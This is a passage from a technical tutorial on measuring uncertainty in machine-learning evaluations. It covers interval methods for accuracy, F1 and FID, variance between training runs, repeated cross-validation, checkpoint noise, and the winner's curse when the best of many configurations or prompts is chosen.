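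No other analysis of the same 1,000 results solves this. In that 37% of sets, a permutation test, which randomly swaps results, would give a minuscule p-value. The configurations do differ, but the test would favour the worse one. The developer needs information from outside the set, such as logs of past incidents or a separate set of cases chosen to provoke the expensive mistake. Reporting the frequency of the mistake separately from the average saving also makes it obvious how little evidence the set provides about the mistake.

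A simple check is to add one made-up instance with the worst plausible outcome and see whether the conclusion still holds. Here, one $100 mistake turns the average gain of $0.05 into an average loss of $0.05, so the conclusion holds only if such mistakes are rarer than we can establish from the data.

### Scores that are not averages

The central limit theorem is about averages, but it carries over to scores computed from averages by a smooth formula, if there is enough data. F1, the score for the flaw detectors in tissue slides, is an example:

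F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of true positives (cases correctly found), FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. Approximating this formula by a straight line near the observed value, a technique known as the delta method, gives the score SD:

score SD of F1 = √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)/(2TP + FP + FN))

Correct negatives don't affect F1. Suppose 30 of 1,000 texts are about the topic of interest, and a classifier finds 24 of them with 6 false positives. Its F1 is 48/60, or 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.057. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of 0.013. The 1,000 texts therefore measure F1 about as precisely as 50 questions would measure an accuracy of 80%.

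Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small sets, bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than they should. Their Bayesian alternative adds one to each of the four counts (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives), draws many plausible sets of underlying rates from the resulting distribution, and computes F1 for each draw. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes a similar correction to the bootstrap, adding one or two invented instances of each of the four kinds to the data before resampling. This prevents the interval from collapsing when the classifier made no false positives or no false negatives.

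Corpus BLEU, the word-overlap score for translations, is another such formula. It adds up the matching word sequences over the whole test set before computing ratios, so it isn't the average of the sentences' scores. The developer has to resample whole sentences with their translations and recompute BLEU from the new totals each time.

#### FID

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is a standard score for image generators, and resampling distorts it. An image-recognition network converts each real and each generated image into a list of numbers. FID compares the mean μ and covariance matrix A of the generated images' numbers with the mean ν and covariance matrix B of the real ones:

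FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A + B − 2(AB)^½)

A lower FID is better, and a perfect generator would have an FID of 0. But two finite samples from the same source almost never have exactly the same mean, so the measured distance is positive even when the true distance is zero. FID measured on a finite sample is therefore too high on average, especially when the sample is small.

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the size of this bias depends on the generator. Generator A can therefore beat generator B just because its bias is smaller, even if both are scored on the same number of images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructed examples in which the measured FID usually ranks two sources in the wrong order. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) reports that in one of these examples the order is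 consistently wrong even with 50,000 samples. Because this error is systematic, a small bootstrap SD does not rule it out. Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to compute FID at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite number of images.

The bootstrap adds to the bias, because each resample leaves out some images and repeats others, which makes the generator look less varied than it is. *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026) reports this for its own generator and a rival, each scored on 50,000 generated images and 50 resamples of them:

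| Generator and image type | FID on all images | Average over resamples | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, bedrooms | 5.86 | 6.14 | 6.03–6.22 |
| Rival, bedrooms | 6.21 | 6.48 | 6.39–6.55 |
| New model, churches | 5.32 | 5.59 | 5.50–5.67 |
| Rival, churches | 5.47 | 5.71 | 5.66–5.77 |

All four FID scores lie outside their own 95% intervals. The SD over resamples is 0.03 or 0.04, and resampling shifted each score by about seven SDs. On bedrooms, the two generators' scores shifted by nearly the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed. On churches, the gap shrank from 0.15 to 0.12. The resampled SDs may still be roughly right, but the intervals should not be read as ranges for the FID.

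Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, work around the problem by drawing 15,823 images for each resample, so that about 10,000 of them are distinct. This reduces the extra bias but does not remove it, because an image drawn twice still counts twice. Since a generator can produce new images at will, it is cleaner to generate fresh sets of the full size and take the SD of their FIDs. These sets have only the ordinary bias for their size.

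### Results in two clusters

Agents often have success rates near 100% on some tasks and near 0% on others. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, found this pattern in its own evaluations and simulated the coverage of different intervals under it. With three runs per task configuration, which is typical in that field, the normal interval for a configuration's success rate had a coverage of 25%. If the true rate is 95%, three runs all succeed 86% of the time, and the interval then runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%, even with a single run, but the interval is wider, running from 44% to 100% when all three runs succeed.

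Averaging over many independent tasks removes the two clusters, as it does for zeros and ones. The average score has two clusters only if one event affects many results at once. Suppose all 100 tasks in an evaluation need the same login, which fails in one evaluation out of ten, and the agent otherwise solves 80% of the tasks. The score is then either about 80% or 0. Its mean is 72%, which the agent rarely scores, and its SD is 24 points. Resampling the tasks from an evaluation in which the login worked gives an SD of only 4 points. The developer can find the second cluster only by repeating the whole evaluation. The login's failure rate and the score when it works describe the result better than a mean and an SD.

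The computer-use study found a less extreme form of the same problem when it compared versions of the bootstrap for an agent's score on the whole benchmark. Resampling only the repeated runs gave 17% coverage. Resampling the task configurations too raised coverage to 56%, and resampling the scenarios they belong to as well raised it to 95%.

### Checking the shape

A developer who has already computed thousands of resampled gaps can check in a minute whether they are normally distributed. A histogram of the gaps should look like a symmetric bell. A quantile plot is more sensitive in the tails, which determine significance. To make one, the developer sorts the gaps and plots each against the value that a normal distribution would have at the same rank. Normal gaps lie on a straight line, while a long tail bends away from it at one end.

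An even quicker check is to compare the percentile interval with the normal one. For A and B, the middle 95% of the resampled gaps runs from −0.4 to +2.4 points, and the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 SDs gives the same range. If the two intervals differ noticeably, the normal interval is wrong and the percentile interval may be too.

A formal normality test on the resamples is less useful, because its result depends on how many resamples the developer draws. The gap between A and B has a skewness of 0.02, a harmless departure from normality that a test would easily detect with a million resamples, though it would miss serious departures with 50.

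These checks examine the resampled distribution, which may differ from the true one. If a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, the normal and percentile intervals both start at 85%, while the Wilson interval starts at 76%. The first two agree because both treat the observed failure rate of 5% as the true rate. A smooth histogram also doesn't show that the instances are independent. If several questions share a passage, resampling individual questions can still give a bell curve, but one that is too narrow. In the customer-service example, the set without a costly mistake gives a single spike, which should make a developer suspicious. If the ordinary savings varied from case to case, the same set would give a bell curve, with no visible sign that a costly mistake was missing.

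The most informative check is to count the instances that determine the result. For accuracy, these are the failures or the successes, whichever are fewer. For a paired comparison, they are the instances on which the two configurations disagree. If some instances count more than others toward the score, the developer can remove the most influential one and see how much the gap between configurations changes.

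### Alternative intervals and tests

The Wilson interval starts from a different question. The normal interval takes the observed accuracy and estimates an SD from it. Wilson's method asks which true accuracies would put the observed one within 1.96 of their own SDs. For an observed accuracy a on n questions and z = 1.96, the answer is

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1−a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Using the Wilson interval is similar to adding about two right and two wrong answers to the data. For A, it runs from 77.4% to 82.4%, compared with 77.5% to 82.5% from the normal formula. The difference is larger on small sets. In an example from Anglin, a classifier finds 88% of 30 cases. The normal interval runs from 76% to nearly 100%, and the Wilson interval from 72% to 96%.

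The Beta–Bernoulli interval is the simplest Bayesian interval. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, then after s right and f wrong answers the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution, which any statistics package can compute in one line. The same formula works for the disagreements between two models. B won 30 of them and A won 20, so B's true share of wins follows a Beta(31, 21) distribution, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. The interval includes an equal split, consistent with the exact test's p-value of 0.20.

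| Method | Suitable for | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval | One accuracy, at any size | Independent right-or-wrong results |
| Clopper–Pearson interval | One accuracy, when coverage must never fall below 95% | Same as Wilson, and usually wider than necessary |
| Beta–Bernoulli interval | One accuracy, or the split of disagreements | Same as Wilson, plus a starting assumption that matters on small sets |
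| Exact test on disagreements | Two models, right-or-wrong results, same instances | Ignores how large the gap is |
| Permutation test | Two models, any score | Assumes that, if there is no difference, the two results on each instance are interchangeable |
| Percentile interval | Any score that can be recomputed on a resample | Too narrow on small sets, and misplaced for scores like FID |

The exact test doesn't assume normality and is easy to compute at any size. Chandrahas's evalci library uses it only below 25 disagreements and switches to a normal approximation with a small correction above that, which makes little practical difference. For permutation tests on 12 or fewer instances, the library tries every possible pattern of swaps. For larger sets it samples patterns at random, so with 10,000 patterns the p-value can't be lower than about 1 in 10,000.

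Many people use the percentile interval when they have little data, but Hesterberg calls this backward because the interval performs worst on small samples. He calculated how much skewed data several intervals need before the error rate on each side is within 10% of its intended value. The ordinary interval, based on the mean and its standard error, needs about 4,800 instances, and the percentile interval needs about 2,400. A version of the ordinary interval with a correction for skewness needs 220, and the bootstrap t interval needs 101. The bootstrap t recomputes the standard error in every resample and records how many standard errors the resampled average lies from the original one. It takes its cutoffs from those ratios instead of using the normal curve's 1.96. This addresses the problem in the 1% example, where a lucky set had both too low a failure rate and too small an SD. It can't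 help if the rare event is missing from the data.

### How many instances are enough

Miller relies on the normal formula and suggests at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations. Wang accepts the formula above about 100 questions, while the full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper advises against it below "a few hundred". All three accept it for sets of thousands, so they disagree about sets of roughly 100 to 500, the size of many agent benchmarks. Large benchmarks are also affected when developers report each category separately, since a category may have only a few dozen questions.

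Bowyer and colleagues do not give an exact cutoff because they think it depends too much on context. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and "perform no worse for large N", so there is no need to decide whether a set is large enough. This is convincing for the accuracy of a single model, where the Wilson interval has no downside, but less so for their paired Bayesian method. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that this method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. This is probably because it draws 10,000 random guesses about the models' accuracies and keeps those that fit the data, and fewer guesses fit as the number of questions grows. The exact test has no such upper limit.

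Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions, and his own software reports no statistics at all below 15.

Wang's limit of 100 questions is reasonable for a model at 80%, where the normal interval's coverage is 93%. For a model at 99%, coverage is only 93% even with Miller's 1,000 questions, because both sets contain only 10 to 20 failures. The number of failures is therefore a better guide than the number of questions to whether the normal approximation is adequate. For two close configurations, the number of disagreements is a better guide still. With 50 disagreements, as for A and B, the normal approximation and the exact test lead to the same decision. With eight disagreements split 7 to 1, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.03 and the exact test gives 0.07, so the decision should be based on the exact test.

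## When the same configuration is trained again

Resampling the 1,000 questions reuses the answers of the same two trained models, so it can only show which of those two is better. A developer who wants to use B's learning rate in the next, larger training run also has to account for variation between training runs. Training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the data, so a second model from configuration A might turn out half a point better or worse than the first.

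### One run of each configuration

Every trained model has a true accuracy, and the true accuracies of models from one configuration scatter around an average. Write σ_T² for their variance and σ² for the variance of one instance's result, which is 0.16 for A. The score of a single run then has

variance = σ_T² + σ²/n

More instances reduce σ²/n and leave σ_T² as it is.

Suppose the training-run SD, σ_T, is 0.5 points. On 1,000 questions, the SD of A's score is then √(0.5² + 1.26²), or 1.36 points, only slightly more than the 1.26 points from the questions alone. The effect on a paired comparison is much larger, because using the same questions for both models cancels much of the instance noise but none of the training-run variation. If V is the variance of the per-question difference and n is the number of questions, the gap has a variance of 2σ_T² + V/n. For A and B, the questions contribute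 an SD of 0.71 points, and the two training runs together contribute another 0.71, so the gap has an SD of 1.0 point. B's one-point lead is therefore one SD, and the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.32, compared with 0.16 when only question noise is counted.

With unlimited questions, V/n goes to zero and the SD of the gap is √2 × 0.5, or 0.71 points. A gap must exceed 1.96 × 0.71, or about 1.4 points, to be significant, and no evaluation set can lower that threshold. Detecting a difference with 80% power requires a true gap of 2 points.

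The ordinary paired test, applied to one run of each configuration, does not account for σ_T. The table shows the effect when two models disagree on 5% of questions and σ_T is 0.5 points. The last column shows how often the test finds a difference between equally good configurations.

| Shared questions | Smallest significant gap, with training-run variation (points) | False positives if the test ignores it |
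|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 17% |
| 3,900 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 85% |

False positives increase with the number of questions because the test gets better at detecting small differences between the two trained models, and such differences nearly always exist. With 3,900 questions, the test would have 80% power to detect a one-point difference between two trained models, but only 24% power to detect a one-point difference between configurations with a correct threshold.

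### Several runs of each configuration

Averaging over R runs reduces the training-run variance to σ_T²/R. With unlimited questions, the usual formula for 80% power becomes

R = 7.85 × 2σ_T² / gap²

If σ_T is 0.5 points, detecting a one-point gap takes four runs of each configuration, and detecting a half-point gap takes 16. These figures assume that the developer already knows σ_T. A t-test, which estimates σ_T from the same runs, needs about six and 17 runs, respectively.

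Instance noise shrinks more slowly, because developers normally score every run on the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model that the configuration produces, and others are ones that some runs get right and others wrong. If σ_s² is the variance from the shared difficulty and σ_r² the variance specific to each run, the two add up to σ², and the average over R runs has

variance = σ_T²/R + σ_s²/n + σ_r²/(nR)

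More runs do nothing about σ_s²/n.

The same split helps measure σ_T. The scores of several runs on the same questions vary more than the runs' true accuracies do, because each run misses different questions by chance. This extra variance is σ_r²/n, where σ_r² is half the share of questions on which two runs disagree. Suppose the scores of five runs of A on the 1,000 questions have an SD of 0.7 points, and any two runs disagree on about 6% of the questions. Then σ_r²/n is 0.03/1,000, which corresponds to an SD of 0.55 points, and σ_T is about √(0.7² − 0.55²), or 0.43 points. This estimate is rough, since an SD from five values has a relative error of about 35%.

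Even one repeat is useful. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, an addition to the training method raised F1 by 0.016, and by 0.019 when the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed. If the first gain had been a fluke of one training run, it would often have vanished or changed sign in the second. Two runs are still too few to put a reliable error bar on the gain. A 95% t-interval from them extends from −0.004 to +0.039.

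### Runs that share their luck

Bouthillier and colleagues compared how much different sources of randomness affect results on five tasks, ranging from classifying images to predicting how molecules bind. They varied one source at a time across 200 training runs and held the others fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Random initialization usually caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. This ranking depends on the size of the test set, because most of the effect of redrawing the data came from the limited number of test instances. On a benchmark of 100,000 questions, random initialization would matter relatively more.

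The usual practice is to repeat training with several random starts and keep everything else the same. If s² is the variance of one run's score and τ is the covariance between the scores of two runs, the average of K runs has

variance = s²/K + τ × (K−1)/K

Adding runs keeps reducing the variance if the runs are independent, because τ is then zero, but the variance never falls below τ if they share a test set or tuned settings.

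The formula explains a result that Bouthillier and colleagues call counterintuitive. Holding a source of randomness fixed makes individual scores vary less, but it makes their average a worse estimate, because the same fixed choice affects every score. When they varied only the random start, the average of 100 runs was no more accurate than the average of about two independent runs. When they varied everything except the search for good settings, 100 runs were as accurate as between two and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. Repeating that search for each of the 100 runs took 1,070 hours of computing, compared with 21 hours when all runs shared the result of one search. They advise varying as many sources as possible, since this takes no extra computing when the developer is already repeating the training.

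They also suggest choosing a winner by the probability that one method beats another in a single run of each. A method counts as better if it wins more than half the time, by more than chance explains, and the data are compatible with a winning rate of at least 75%. For normally distributed scores, a 75% winning rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 SDs of a one-run score. In simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of the differences worth finding. Requiring the two averages to differ by the typical published improvement missed about 90% of them, because that margin is about two SDs of a one-run score, which is far too strict for averages of 50 runs.

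### Repeated splits of a small dataset

In many fields a developer has perhaps 1,000 labelled examples in total for training and testing. Repeated cross-validation sets aside a random 20% for testing, trains on the rest, scores the model, and repeats this with a new random split. Each split needs a new training run, so the scores are averaged over both the randomness of training and the choice of test instances.

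The formula for K runs also applies to K splits. The covariance τ is positive because all the splits come from the same 1,000 examples. If these are unusually easy, every split gets a higher score, and reshuffling won't reveal it. Nadeau and Bengio approximate τ as s² times the test fraction, here 20%. Five splits would then cut the variance to 36% of s², and an unlimited number would cut it to 20%, so there seems to be little reason to go far beyond five.

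*Crossing the Validation Crisis* tested this on datasets large enough to measure each trained model's true performance on at least 60,000 further examples. It reports the benefit as a "sample gain". A gain of 5 means that the average over the splits is as precise as the result from a single split with a test set five times as large. The table compares the paper's simulated gains with those calculated from the approximation. The forest is a collection of 200 decision trees.

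| Splits | Gain from the approximation | Measured, forest | Measured, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 10 |

The forest follows the approximation closely, as does ridge regression, a simple linear method. The neural network does much better, and a method based on random features reached a gain of 15 after 200 splits. On real data (Yelp reviews and images of lymph-node tissue), the gains reached about 11 after 20 splits. These figures are imprecise; for one image classifier with a gain of 10.2, the 95% interval runs from 7.0 to 17.7.

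With 1,000 examples and a test set of 200, a gain of 10 is equivalent to having 2,000 test examples, twice as many as the developer has. This is possible because each example is used to test different models. Whether one model gets an example right depends partly on luck, and averaging over many models removes that luck, just as averaging repeated answers removes answer noise. The gain is therefore largest for methods whose errors change from one training run to the next. Retraining on a fixed split gives a much smaller gain because the test examples never change. In the simulations, 20 fits on one split gave the neural network a gain of 2.1 and ridge regression, which has no randomness, a gain of exactly 1.

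The sample gain covers only the noise from the test data. The researchers subtracted each model's true performance from its score before computing the variance, which removes differences in true quality between the models. A gain of 10 therefore doesn't mean that the developer's estimate of the configuration's average quality has a tenth of the variance.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, explain why the stable methods level off near 5. They separate the variance that comes from having this particular dataset from the variance that comes from how the developer divided it, and more splits reduce only the second. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation tests on each example exactly once, which is equivalent to using a test set five times as large as one fold, so on large datasets almost no variance from dividing remains. In their theory, repetition can still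 help a lot for methods in which combinations of training examples strongly affect the result. This fits the larger gains of the neural network, although O'Connell and Speiser did not study those experiments.

When only five fits are possible, five-fold cross-validation is preferable to random splits, which test some examples twice and others never. In the tissue experiments, five-fold cross-validation gave one network a gain of 6.3 after five fits, compared with 3.5 for random splits, but there was no clear difference after 20 fits. For scores that average over examples, more folds are also, in theory, a better use of a larger budget than more repetitions, under conditions that O'Connell and Speiser consider typical.

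### Why the splits can't supply their own error bar

Dividing the SD of the scores from 20 splits by √20 leaves out the random error that all the splits share, as it did for Strozzi's six splits. The sample variance of the scores estimates s² − τ, not s². With a 20% test fraction and Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, the shortcut gives a variance of 0.04s² for the mean score instead of 0.24s². The error bar is about 2.4 times too short, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 58% of the time.

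Nadeau and Bengio proved in 2003 that no estimate of the variance built from the individual test results and their squares and products is unbiased for every learning method and every kind of data. Bengio and Grandvalet proved a similar result for K-fold cross-validation the following year. Any usable error bar therefore requires an assumption about τ.

Nadeau and Bengio's own correction assumes that the correlation between two split scores equals the test fraction. Its factor of 1/20 + 0.25 gives exactly 0.24s² in the example. O'Connell and Speiser show that the correction is accurate on large datasets only if that correlation is right, as it is for a model trained to minimize the same loss the developer reports. Otherwise the error bar may be too long or too short. Formulas that treat the trained model as fixed can be further off. In one of O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, the terms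 from retraining accounted for 45% of the main part of the variance.

The configuration with the higher average over splits can also be the one that does worse in most comparisons. In the Yelp experiments with 3,000 training reviews, the language model BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, but XLM-RoBERTa did better in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split comparisons. Its average was lower because it sometimes failed to learn. With twenty splits, BERT ranked first in 56% of cases, compared with 24% for one split. A developer who can spot a failed run and restart it may reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

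### What repetition costs

Retraining small models takes little computing time. In the Yelp experiments, training and scoring Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, on 1,000 reviews took about half a minute per split on one GPU, so 20 splits took about 11 minutes. The correlation between models' errors on shared test examples, measured after three splits, also predicts fairly well whether more splits will be worthwhile. Computing time therefore can't explain why fewer than 14% of 10,963 healthcare studies reported using cross-validation, according to a count cited in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*.

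Developers pretraining a large language model, meaning the initial training on vast amounts of text, have no train-test split to reshuffle, because they train on web text and test on a separate benchmark. Each repeat also costs as much as the original run.

Training-run variation is irrelevant when choosing between two finished models, but it can matter even for a model that a laboratory trains only once. Laboratories choose the data mix and learning rate of the large run based on smaller experiments, and often run each of these only once too. These experiments compare configurations, so a lucky run can lead a laboratory to use the wrong setting in the large, expensive run.

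### Checkpoints as a substitute

Scoring several checkpoints from one training run is a way to look for noise that takes less compute than retraining. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Signal and Noise*. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter language models, varying the random initialization in ten and the order of the data in the other ten, and scored about 3,200 checkpoints.

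Over the last 30 training checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, still varied over a range of 1.7 points. The range of 30 independent normal values averages about four SDs, so the SD is roughly 0.4 points. A developer who compares only final checkpoints is therefore comparing one score drawn at random from such a range for each model.

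Some of this movement may not be a change in quality. The full ARC Challenge test set has 1,172 questions. If the researchers used all of them, even equally good checkpoints would have an SD of 0.4 points when any two disagreed on about 4% of the questions.

Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints usually also varied more between models with different random starts or data orders. The R², the share of the differences between benchmarks that a straight-line fit explains, was 0.82 for the random start, 0.86 for the data order and 0.95 for the variation over the whole training run. Heineman and colleagues therefore measure noise as the SD of the last checkpoints divided by their average score.

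A high R² means that checkpoint noise is a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but the two SDs can still differ. All checkpoints of a run share its random start and data order, so a lucky run raises all their scores without this showing in their spread. The researchers measured the effect of the random start by averaging each run's last checkpoints and comparing the averages across runs, so the differences between runs add to the checkpoint noise. A developer could measure the ratio of the two SDs on small models and apply it to the checkpoint SD of a large one, but this assumes that the ratio is the same at both sizes. The 20 models were all one size, so they can't confirm this.

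Estimating the SD also takes many checkpoints. For a model with seven billion parameters on ARC Challenge, the SD of 20 checkpoints was within 20% of the SD of all 30 in 98% of random draws. That figure is too optimistic, because 20 checkpoints drawn from 30 make up most of the set they are compared with. The SD of 20 independent checkpoints has about a 78% chance of being within 20% of the true SD.

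An estimate based on the number of questions would miss some of this noise. The researchers mention BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts, as a benchmark with little statistical noise from its questions but large jumps in score between checkpoints. A slight shift in a model's preference for "yes" would probably change many answers at once, which σ²/n doesn't account for.

### Small models as a substitute

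Laboratories also run small experiments and hope that the best configuration will still be best at a larger size. Heineman and colleagues tested this with 25 training-data mixes, checking whether small models ranked each pair of mixes in the same order as models with about a billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that both sizes ranked in the same order, and guessing would give 50%.

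They compared decision accuracy with a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark. The signal is the largest gap between any two of the 25 models, and the noise is the SD over the last checkpoints, with both divided by the average score. The ratio predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79 (R² = 0.63), but neither the signal nor the noise did so alone. A benchmark is useful for choosing between configurations if the differences between their scores are large compared with the noise.

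The table lists the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models in predicting the order of the one-billion-parameter models on a few benchmarks. It also includes bits per byte, an alternative score that measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer's text.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Decision accuracy, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
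|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 83% | 44.8 | 95% |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 27.9 | 68% | 61.8 | 85% |

On the two mathematics tests, small models were too weak for the usual score to separate the data mixes, and choosing a mix by that score was no better than chance. Bits per byte separated the mixes well because it responds to partial progress. TriviaQA had the highest ratio in the table for the usual score but a decision accuracy of only 68%, so the ratio is a rough guide. One very bad data mix is enough to produce a large signal, even if the other 24 can't be told apart.

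Averaging the scores of a run's last few checkpoints takes almost no extra compute and helped a little. Doing so for both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%, but changed it by less than a point on most individual benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues point out that averaging checkpoints reduces only one of many sources of noise.

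Repeating the small runs with different random starts measures σ_T only at the small size. If B beats A in each of six small runs, the developer can be fairly confident that B is better for small models, but more small runs won't reduce the uncertainty about whether B is better for large ones. Similarly, repeated fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task) from a single pretrained model measures the randomness of fine-tuning but not of pretraining, because all the repeats share the same pretraining run.

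## Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers rarely compare just two configurations. They may try dozens of learning rates, data mixes or prompts and keep the configuration with the highest validation score. That score usually overestimates the configuration's true performance. Even if each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, picking the highest favors configurations that got lucky on the validation set.

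### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose 20 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer scores each on its own 1,000 questions, so each score has an SD of 1.26 points. Because the configurations are equally good, only luck determines which one scores highest. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about auctions, where the winner is the bidder with the largest error if the item is worth the same to everyone.

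The size of this luck is the score SD times the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Equally good candidates | Average maximum (SDs) | Excess of the winner's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 |

With 20 candidates, the winner scores about 82.4% on average, although its true accuracy is 80%.

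When the candidates differ in true quality, the winner's lead is partly real. Let s be the SD of their true accuracies, e the score SD and m the average maximum from the table. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, split the winner's lead over the average candidate into a real part, m × s²/√(s² + e²), and a lucky part, m × e²/√(s² + e²). If s is 1 point and e is 1.26 points, the winner of 20 appears 3.0 points better than average but is really 1.2 points better. The search still helped, though the truly best of the 20 would be about 1.9 points better than average.

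A method that gets more tries tends to get a higher best score. If researchers try 20 settings of their own method and five of a rival's, and all 25 are equally good, their method's best score will be about 0.9 points higher on average. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies a way of reporting the expected best score for any smaller number of tries. Given B scores sorted from lowest to highest, the expected best of n tries gives the score in position i the weight (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ. This allows a fair comparison at equal budgets, but it still overestimates accuracy on new questions because it averages maxima that are partly due to luck.

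Candidates with noisier scores also win more often than they should. *Decision System Engineering* gives the example of a bidder with a perfect estimate competing against nine bidders with noisy ones. The first bidder wins only if all nine others estimate too low, which happens about one time in 500. A configuration scored on 10,000 questions is at a similar disadvantage against nine others scored on 100 each.

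### When the candidates share their noise

Developers normally score all candidates on the same questions, so part of the error in each score is common to all of them. This part has no influence on which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero over many possible sets. Only the errors specific to each candidate inflate the winner's score. If any two equally good candidates' scores have a correlation of ρ, the average excess is

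m × score SD × √(1 − ρ)

For 20 candidates and a score SD of 1.26 points, the excess falls from 2.4 points with uncorrelated scores to 1.7 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.9 at a correlation of 0.84. A and B have a correlation of 0.84 when they disagree on 5% of questions. Luck shared by all the candidates still adds noise to the winner's score, so the score can be off by much more than 0.9 points.

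Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 software tasks, the two leaders were tied at 79.2%. If all 173 entries were equally good and their errors independent, the excess would be nearly 5 points. Their estimate was only 0.9 points, because most entries are clearly worse than the leaders and many errors are shared. That is still larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025, which had a median of 0.8 points.

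Their method resamples tasks for all entries together:

1. Draw a resample of 268 of the 500 tasks, with replacement, and rank the entries on it.
2. Subtract the resample winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the resample.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because smaller sets are noisier.

Resamples of all 500 tasks would work less well. The leader's observed lead is partly luck, but resampling preserves all of it, so the leader wins too many resamples and the estimated excess is too small. Smaller resamples are noisier, so accidental leads matter less.

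The researchers checked the correction by choosing the leader on half of the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was 2.4 points too high on average before the correction and 0.7 points off after it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a simulation study of similar corrections, found that they help most when candidates are nearly tied. Such corrections are usually unnecessary when one candidate is far ahead, and an aggressive one can make the estimate too low.

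### Rescoring the winner

Scoring the winner on instances that played no part in choosing it is more reliable. Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2009) set aside such a test set in *ParamILS*, a system that searches for good algorithm settings, because the score on the selection instances is biased. The new score still has its ordinary SD, but no bias from selection. To estimate an improvement, the developer should also rescore the old configuration on the same fresh instances.

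Running the winner again on the old questions averages out lucky answers, but its score is still too high because those questions happen to suit it. The fresh set works only once. If the developer rescores five finalists on it and keeps the best, the winner's new score is again too high, by the amount expected for five candidates instead of 20.

Hu and Tang tested selection without fresh instances by having language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four candidates, and the best one on a small validation set was kept if it beat the current instructions. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the validation set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. They also tested GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, starting from its own best program. With 16 validation questions, the reported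 gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Rescoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions added only a tenth to the compute for a loop with 16 validation questions. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred questions.

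### The Resolution Hypothesis

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, November 2026) is a large study of how noise affects agent evolution, in which the language model stays fixed while a search improves the prompts, written skills, memories or program code around it. A model writes the candidates, and the search usually keeps the ones that score best. The researchers hypothesize that the bottleneck is recognizing improvements rather than proposing them. They define an evaluation's "resolution" as the smallest improvement it can reliably tell from noise.

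The study tested seven methods with six models on four benchmarks. It ran each method at least eight times for each combination of model and benchmark it covered, and scored every resulting agent up to 16 times. This took 1,030 runs and over 2.1 million test trajectories (attempts at a task).

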